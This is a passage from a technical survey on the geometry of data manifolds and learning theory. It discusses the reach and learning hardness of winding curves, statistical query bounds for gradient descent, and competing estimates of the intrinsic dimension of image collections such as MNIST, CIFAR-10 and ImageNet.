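A large enough reach by itself limits a manifold's volume. The cube [0, 1]^D fits in a ball of radius √D/2. If the manifold's reach is at least eight times that radius, it can bend so little inside the ball that its volume is at most polynomial in D. Kiani and colleagues conclude that their result is nearly tight, because learning can be exponentially hard if the reach grows more slowly than √D and is easy if it grows faster. The case where the reach grows in proportion to √D remains open.

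However, only manifolds with an edge, such as a slightly bent sheet, can have a reach large enough to be on the easy side of this threshold. As Wu and Maggioni point out, the reach of a closed manifold (compact and without an edge) can't exceed the radius of a ball that contains it, so inside the cube it is at most √D/2. For closed manifolds, a bound on the reach therefore guarantees little unless it is within a constant factor of the largest possible value.

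The Gray-code construction stops working in the open case. If the reach is 0.05√D, for instance, the curve has room for 100 different bits no matter how large D is, so the number of queries no longer grows with D. Some other manifold with the same reach might still be exponentially long.

### The training experiments

Kiani and colleagues also trained networks in both settings. In the easy setting, the inputs were vectors of length 1 in a random ten-dimensional subspace. They call this a ten-dimensional sphere, though its intrinsic dimension is 9. The targets came from a family of networks that is provably hard for a broad class of algorithms to learn when the inputs are Gaussian and fill all D dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on 1,000 examples, reached a low test error at every D they tried. Targets with random weights gave similar results.

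In the hard setting, the inputs came from the winding curve with reach 0.5, and the targets were random parities. The network had one hidden layer of width 2D, more than enough to represent the parities, and received fresh examples at every step. It learned them only when D was small. A network with three hidden layers of the same width did no better, and changing the learning rate made little difference.

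These results agree with the theorems, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manifold, because the targets changed along with the inputs. Training networks on the same kind of target over a short curve and a long one would have been a better test. The sphere is also an unusually easy manifold. Like the circle in Tiwari and Konidaris's experiment, it lies in a flat subspace, so D unsurprisingly hardly mattered.

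### From statistical queries to gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, is not strictly a statistical query algorithm. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when the difference matters. Suppose the computer rounds each gradient to multiples of ρ. If the batch size is well above log(D)/ρ², gradient descent can learn no more than statistical queries can. But if the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. This second limit is 128 examples with 10 bits of precision and about two million with 24 bits.

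Ordinary training can therefore fall outside the range where the lower bound strictly applies. But the imitation requires a specially designed network and starting weights, and nothing suggests that standard networks, such as those used in the failed runs on the winding curve, arrive at it by chance.

Another weakness of the lower bound is that a particular parity could still be easy, even though every algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir address this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise in each step. For any fixed parity of enough random bits, the network's output stays almost uncorrelated with the label unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits in S. With 3,072 inputs, 3,072 neurons, noise of 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem applies to parities of about 1,600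 bits or more. The correlation is then below 10^(−38) with near certainty at ordinary step sizes. The theorem assumes uniformly random bits and a loss that measures only correlation, so it doesn't directly cover the winding curve.

The obstacle to learning can be a saddle point rather than a bad local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model made of small weight tables arranged in a tree, which can represent the parity of all n input bits. The paper rules out bad local minima that obstruct learning, at least among solutions of minimum norm. But the loss has a saddle point that becomes flatter as n grows. A path leads downhill from it, but the path has order at least n/2, so the descent can't be detected from the first n/2 − 1 derivatives along it.

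### How special the hard case is

Parity is hard because the bits are evenly balanced. Suppose instead that each bit is 0 with probability 95%, and S contains ten bits. If we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1 for both bits and labels, the average product of the label and a bit is about 0.39 for bits in S and 0.31 for all others. A learner using queries with tolerance 0.03 can tell these apart and so find S one bit at a time. With balanced bits, both averages are zero. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the general point that parities become much easier for gradient descent when the input bits are biased.

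*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) shows that the problem extends beyond parities and particular losses. If the labels of two random inputs are almost independent across a class of targets, gradients carry very little information about which target is correct. This holds for any regular network and loss, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. Whether photographs resemble the hard case therefore depends on their labels and on how densely they fill different parts of their manifold, as well as on the manifold's shape. A network with a single hidden layer does far better than guessing on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 labels don't behave like a large parity.

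A recent result on document search has the same structure as the winding curve. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) consider systems that turn a query into a vector and return the documents with the most similar vectors. They construct a task, which they call contrived, that a small ReLU network with one hidden layer can solve perfectly. However, statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to do noticeably better than chance on it, while Gaussian elimination again solves it in polynomial time.

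In experiments on real documents, Wikum and colleagues used the right answers to compute the best vector for each query separately. On nearly every collection, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on average, while trained encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On a benchmark of difficult questions, two encoders found 96% and 98% of the right documents for their training queries, but only 15% and 25% for new ones. Computational hardness is not the only possible explanation. A single small encoder may be unable to produce all of the best vectors, or there could have been too few training queries.

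Kiani and colleagues place real image data between their easy and hard cases because their estimates of its intrinsic dimension vary widely from class to class. Checking this would require knowing the volume of the data manifold, and Koulakis and Seibold (2026) note in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that neither reach nor volume is usually observable in realistic data. Their method measures both accurately, but only for families of images generated by varying up to four or five known factors, such as position and rotation.

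## What has been measured about the shape of real data

Researchers have measured the intrinsic dimension of real data far more often than its reach, volume or curvature. Intrinsic dimension also matters most in the bounds on network size for data on manifolds, where it appears as an exponent. But estimates of it for the same image collection can differ by a factor of seven.

### Dimension from distances between neighbours

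The most common estimators use how quickly data points accumulate around a given point. Doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the number of points in it if the data lie on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d on a d-dimensional manifold. Levina and Bickel turned this into a formula. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

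1 / (average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1).

For example, if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the logarithms of 2/1 and 2/1.5 are 0.69 and 0.29. Their average is 0.49, and the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, about 2. At distances 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the estimate is 7.4. In high dimensions, the neighbours are almost equally distant because most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

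Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this formula to standard image collections, averaging the logarithms over all images before inverting:

| Neighbours | MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 38 |
| k = 10 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 43 |
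| k = 20 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 43 |

The usual figures of about 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet come from the last row. Each ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, so even the highest estimate is tiny in comparison.

Pope and colleagues attribute the rise with k to a known bias of the estimator. However, for evenly spread random points, the expected value of the average logarithm is 1/d for every k. The rise looks more like the result of dividing the sum of the logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1, which would halve the estimate at k = 3 but lower it by only 5% at k = 20. Undoing this gives 26, 28, 28 and 27 for CIFAR-10, and 52, 51, 48 and 45 for ImageNet. If that is what happened, the estimates depend on k much less than they appear to in the table.

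The choice of estimator matters more. Pope and colleagues tried three other methods, which gave dimensions of 96, 11 and 7 for CIFAR-10. One of these, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours and gave MNIST a higher dimension (15) than CIFAR-10 (11). Pope and colleagues preferred the Levina–Bickel formula because the other methods did badly on generated images of known dimension.

### Images of known dimension

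For that test, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. If only m of the numbers vary and the rest stay at zero, the images have dimension at most m, because a ReLU network cannot add dimensions. These are the estimates for 10,000 generated pictures of basenji dogs, with k = 20:

| Numbers that vary | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
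| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

For m up to 16, the estimates exceed m, the upper limit on the true dimension. Beyond m = 32, they hardly change. This may be because the images vary in only about 32 ways, or because the estimator cannot go higher with 10,000 images.

In another of their experiments, the estimate was far below the true dimension. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 that varied in 256 independent directions, so the true dimension was at least 256, but the estimate with k = 5 rose only from 21 to 27.6. With 2,560 noise directions, it reached 197. An estimate near 30 is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds.

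Limited sample size is part of the reason that estimates of intrinsic dimension come out too low. On a manifold of dimension d, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2^d times as many points. With realistic samples, the neighbours stay far away, and the manifold's edges and curvature distort the estimate. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this underestimation becomes drastic as the true dimension grows.

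*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compares ten estimators on 24 synthetic manifolds. On cube-shaped manifolds of dimension 10, 24 and 70, the Levina–Bickel formula gave 8.7, 17.2 and 35.7. Three of the other estimators came within about one of the correct value each time, so underestimation is avoidable on clean data. However, one of these three, which counts the main directions in each neighbourhood, gave 2 for a one-dimensional spiral. Photographs have no known correct value for comparison. Even for MNIST, *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) lists the true dimension as unknown.

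### Dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in small steps. At each step, it computes the direction in which to move the noisy image to make it more probable. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the noise is slight, this direction points directly towards the manifold. The directions computed at points around an image therefore span the space perpendicular to the manifold, and subtracting that space's dimension from the ambient dimension D gives the intrinsic dimension.

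Suppose the data lie on a straight line in three-dimensional space. For points scattered around one spot on the line, the shortest path back to the line is perpendicular to it. These denoising directions span a plane, so they have rank 2, and the estimated dimension is 3 − 2 = 1.

Kiani and colleagues used this method on images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 possible dimensions, one class at a time. The estimates for MNIST range from 66 for the ones to 120 for the twos, with an average of 97. For Fashion-MNIST they range from 125 for sneakers to 596 for pullovers. By this estimate, pullovers have about three quarters of the possible dimensions, so they are hardly low-dimensional.

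### Why the estimates disagree

The two estimates probably differ mainly because the methods measure at different scales. Consider 100 points scattered along a ribbon that is 100 units long and 0.1 wide. Neighbouring points are about one unit apart, so the distances between them depend almost entirely on their positions along the ribbon's length, and the estimated dimension is about 1. A diffusion model that removes noise of size 0.01 could also detect the width, so the estimate would be 2.

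Distances between separate photographs also depend mainly on the largest variations, such as pose and lighting. Denoising directions can also reveal slight variations, such as small changes in the edge of a pen stroke. A shortage of samples alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the neighbour and diffusion estimates. On the cube-shaped manifold, the neighbour formula still found about half of the 70 dimensions, but its estimate for MNIST is about an eighth of the diffusion estimate.

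The diffusion estimates also have errors. On spheres in 100-dimensional space, Kiani and colleagues obtained 12, 47 and 82 for true dimensions of 10, 50 and 90, which is fairly accurate. But their method weights each direction by the square of the fraction by which its strength falls short of the strongest one, with no sharp cutoff between perpendicular and tangent directions. If the model learned 700 perpendicular directions of an image with a shortfall of 30% each, they would wrongly add 700 × 0.09 = 63 to the estimate.

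Estimates of dimension can also be too low. In *Losing dimensions* (2024), a diffusion model underestimated the dimension of a flat manifold when trained on too few examples from it.

The estimates also depend on resolution. When Kiani and colleagues shrank the Fashion-MNIST images to 12 by 12 pixels, the number of pixels fell by a factor of 5.4 and the average estimate fell by a factor of 7.5, from 299 to 40. Differences in the clothes' shapes don't depend on resolution, so much of the higher estimate must come from fine detail.

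Neither method is simply wrong, but the size bounds for manifolds require a single value for the dimension d. For a target function with two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the leading term in these bounds is about 3 million when d = 13 and more than 10^48 when d = 97.

### Classes with different dimensions

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one per class. A single manifold would have the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 8 can probably vary in more ways than a 1.

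To test whether the classes are separate, they used generators that transform random noise continuously. The possible outputs of such a generator always form one connected set, so it has to produce some images between the classes. They compared one generator for the whole collection with a set of generators for the individual classes, using the same total amount of computation. They measured quality by the FID score, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better):

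| Generators | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 146.7 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 133.3 |
| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 154.7 |

The random groups show that the extra weights do not explain the improvement. But on the house numbers, random groups did slightly better than classes, and on CIFAR-100 the class generators did much worse than a single generator. Brown and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the small number of images per class. The positive results are good evidence that classes form clusters, but weaker evidence for gaps between the clusters, because a generator for one class would also have an easier task if thin bridges of unusual images connected them.

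The neighbour formula's dimension estimates varied widely between classes in every collection except the house numbers. A single estimate for a mixed collection can mislead, as an artificial example shows. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers by varying 120 numbers, and another 64,000 by varying only one. The formula gave 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined. Because it averages logarithms before inverting, combining the sets amounts to taking the harmonic mean of their estimates, here 5.3, which is close to the smaller one. But a size bound has to cover the class with the largest dimension.

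On CIFAR-100, classes of higher estimated dimension were harder to classify, but the correlation between dimension and accuracy was weak, ranging from −0.24 to −0.27 across three networks, so dimension accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in accuracy between classes. Giving high-dimensional classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%. Brown and colleagues note that some classes may overlap and that dimension could vary within a class.

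### Dimension and the number of examples

Pope and colleagues tested more directly whether higher-dimensional data require more training examples. They trained the same network to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the image generator's input numbers. The network needed more examples to reach a given test error when more of these inputs varied. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels per side had little effect on how many examples it needed.

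This agrees with the theory, but both comparisons have weaknesses. Letting more numbers vary also makes the pictures more diverse, so the two breeds may become harder to distinguish for reasons other than dimension. The enlargement only copied existing pixels, so it increased D without adding detail.

On pairs of classes from real collections, the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension, from MNIST (the lowest) through house numbers and CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. But some of the curves crossed when there were few examples, and the difference between house numbers and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their dimensions suggested. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is not the only property that matters. The collections also differ in how similar their classes look, and the comparison does not control for this.

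### Testing for a manifold

All of these estimates assume that there is a manifold to measure. Without further conditions, no finite data set could contradict that assumption, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, therefore ask whether the data lie close to a d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V and reach at least τ. Their algorithm decides between two statements, at least one of which is true:

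- A manifold with slightly weaker limits on volume and reach has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data.
- No manifold with slightly stricter limits has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

Here "slightly" means by a factor C that depends only on d. The test needs on the order of N · log⁴(N/ε)/ε² samples, where N = V(τ^(−d) + (ετ)^(−d/2)), regardless of the ambient dimension. A surface of volume 1 with τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 requires about 2 × 10^11 samples. The number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of samples, so nobody can run this test on a real image collection.

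Some small image patches seem to form a simple shape. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. The result describes only these patches, which have nine coordinates each, and not whole photographs.

Some evidence from language models goes against the manifold hypothesis. A language model represents each token by a vector called its embedding. If the embeddings near a token lay on a manifold of dimension d and low curvature, the number within a distance r of the token would grow like r^d, and a plot of the log of this number against log r would be a straight line with slope d. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests this around individual tokens and rejects the hypothesis for some tokens in each of the four models it examines. A weaker hypothesis allows extra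 dimensions at small distances, as noise around a manifold would produce, so the slope may fall as r grows but should not rise. The paper also rejects this weaker hypothesis for some tokens.

Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is finite, and any finite set has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense, so no test is needed. They exempt images from this argument, but it also applies to stored photographs with 256 possible levels per pixel value. Dimension is therefore a useful description of data only over some range of distances, and the MNIST results show how much it can depend on that range.

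### Reach, curvature and the gap between classes

For points p and q on a manifold, let h be the distance from q to the tangent space at p. The reach is the smallest value of ‖p − q‖²/(2h) over all pairs. For opposite points on a circle of radius 1, ‖p − q‖ and h are both 2, so the value is 4/4 = 1. A single pair can determine the reach, so a sample that misses that pair gives too high an estimate.

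Koulakis and Seibold avoid this problem by generating images on a dense grid. One of their collections shows a square, an ellipse or a heart at many sizes, angles and positions, and another is based on photographs of 20 objects. They compare images one step apart on the grid to find the tangent directions, then use these to calculate volume, curvature and reach. Halving the step reduces the error in volume and curvature to about a quarter.

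This depends on being able to generate every intermediate image. For ordinary samples, Aamari and colleagues give convergence rates for the case in which the tangent directions are already known. If a bottleneck determines the reach, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) with n samples, so halving it when d = 26 takes 67 million times as many samples. If curvature determines the reach, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−2/(3d−1)), and at that rate halving the error takes about 400 billion times as many.

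The gap between two class manifolds is also hard to measure. The smallest distance between sampled images from different classes is only an upper bound on the gap, because closer pairs may exist outside the sample.

Separation is easier to measure after a trained network has turned the images into features. In *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear boundary between two classes and counted how many other examples fell in a thin strip around it, relative to the strip's width and the size of the smaller class. On 40 pairs of CIFAR-100 classes and four pretrained networks, the correlation between this measure and the number of labelled examples a classifier later needed was between 0.78 and 0.83, depending on how they chose the examples to label.

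This relation is much stronger than the one between dimension and accuracy on CIFAR-100, though the two experiments involve predicting different things. Fitting the boundary requires labels, and the measure describes one network's features rather than the gap between the original images.

### Dimension of learned features and test error

Several recent papers estimate the dimension of a network's features instead of its inputs, and use it to predict test error. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, prove a bound on the difference between a network's error on n examples and its error on the whole distribution. The main term is of order

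K · n^(−1/d),

where d is the dimension of the features in some layer and K reflects how strongly the later layers, and the best possible predictor, react to changes in those features. For d = 10, halving this term takes 1,024 times as many examples.

The main experiment used five residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each class in each network was one data point, giving 50 points for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Classes whose final features had a higher estimated dimension tended to have a larger generalization gap. Lower dimension was also associated with higher test accuracy among ten image models on ImageNet and among twelve language models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

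The theorem does not explain these results. It assumes the network is fixed independently of the n examples, and a standard inequality then guarantees that the difference shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the dimension. For d above 2, this is faster than n^(−1/d). The usual gap between training and test error arises because training fits the network to its examples, and the theorem does not account for that fitting.

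The estimates also probably do not measure dimension. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues used 500 images per class and 100 to 500 neighbours, and the relation became stronger as the number of neighbours grew. With so many neighbours, the formula describes the spread of the whole class rather than the dimension near a point.

Schulte and Rügamer identify a similar problem in studies that estimate the data's dimension at each layer of a network. The estimates typically rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. But nearly all layers can stretch distances by only a limited factor, and such layers cannot increase the dimension of the data, so the rise must come from the estimator. In three language models, the estimates followed a measure of how evenly the features' variance is spread over different directions. The variance can become more evenly spread from layer to layer while the true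 dimension stays the same or falls.

*IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) estimates dimension by connecting all the points with the shortest network of lines and measuring how its total length grows with the number of points n. In d dimensions, the length grows like n^((d−1)/d), so quadrupling the number of points in a square doubles the length, while extra points on a curve add almost none. The method does not use ratios of neighbour distances, and it works even for evenly spaced points on a curve. TwoNN fails there because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is zero and the estimate is infinite.

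Across 33 image models trained without labels, the dimension measured by this method was negatively correlated with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's features. On four image collections, the rank correlation was about −0.8 by Spearman's measure and −0.6 by Kendall's. The Kendall figure means that the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 80% of pairs. Dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other collections. However, the models differed in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both dimension and accuracy.

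Yu and colleagues lowered the estimated dimension of a small fully connected network's features by narrowing its third layer from 100 neurons to 10, but the generalization gap did not fall consistently. They attribute this to the narrower network being more sensitive to changes in its features, as an upper bound on this sensitivity, calculated from the weights, suggested.

The relation can even reverse: in the experiments of Chou and colleagues, networks with a lower manifold dimension generally did worse on new classes.
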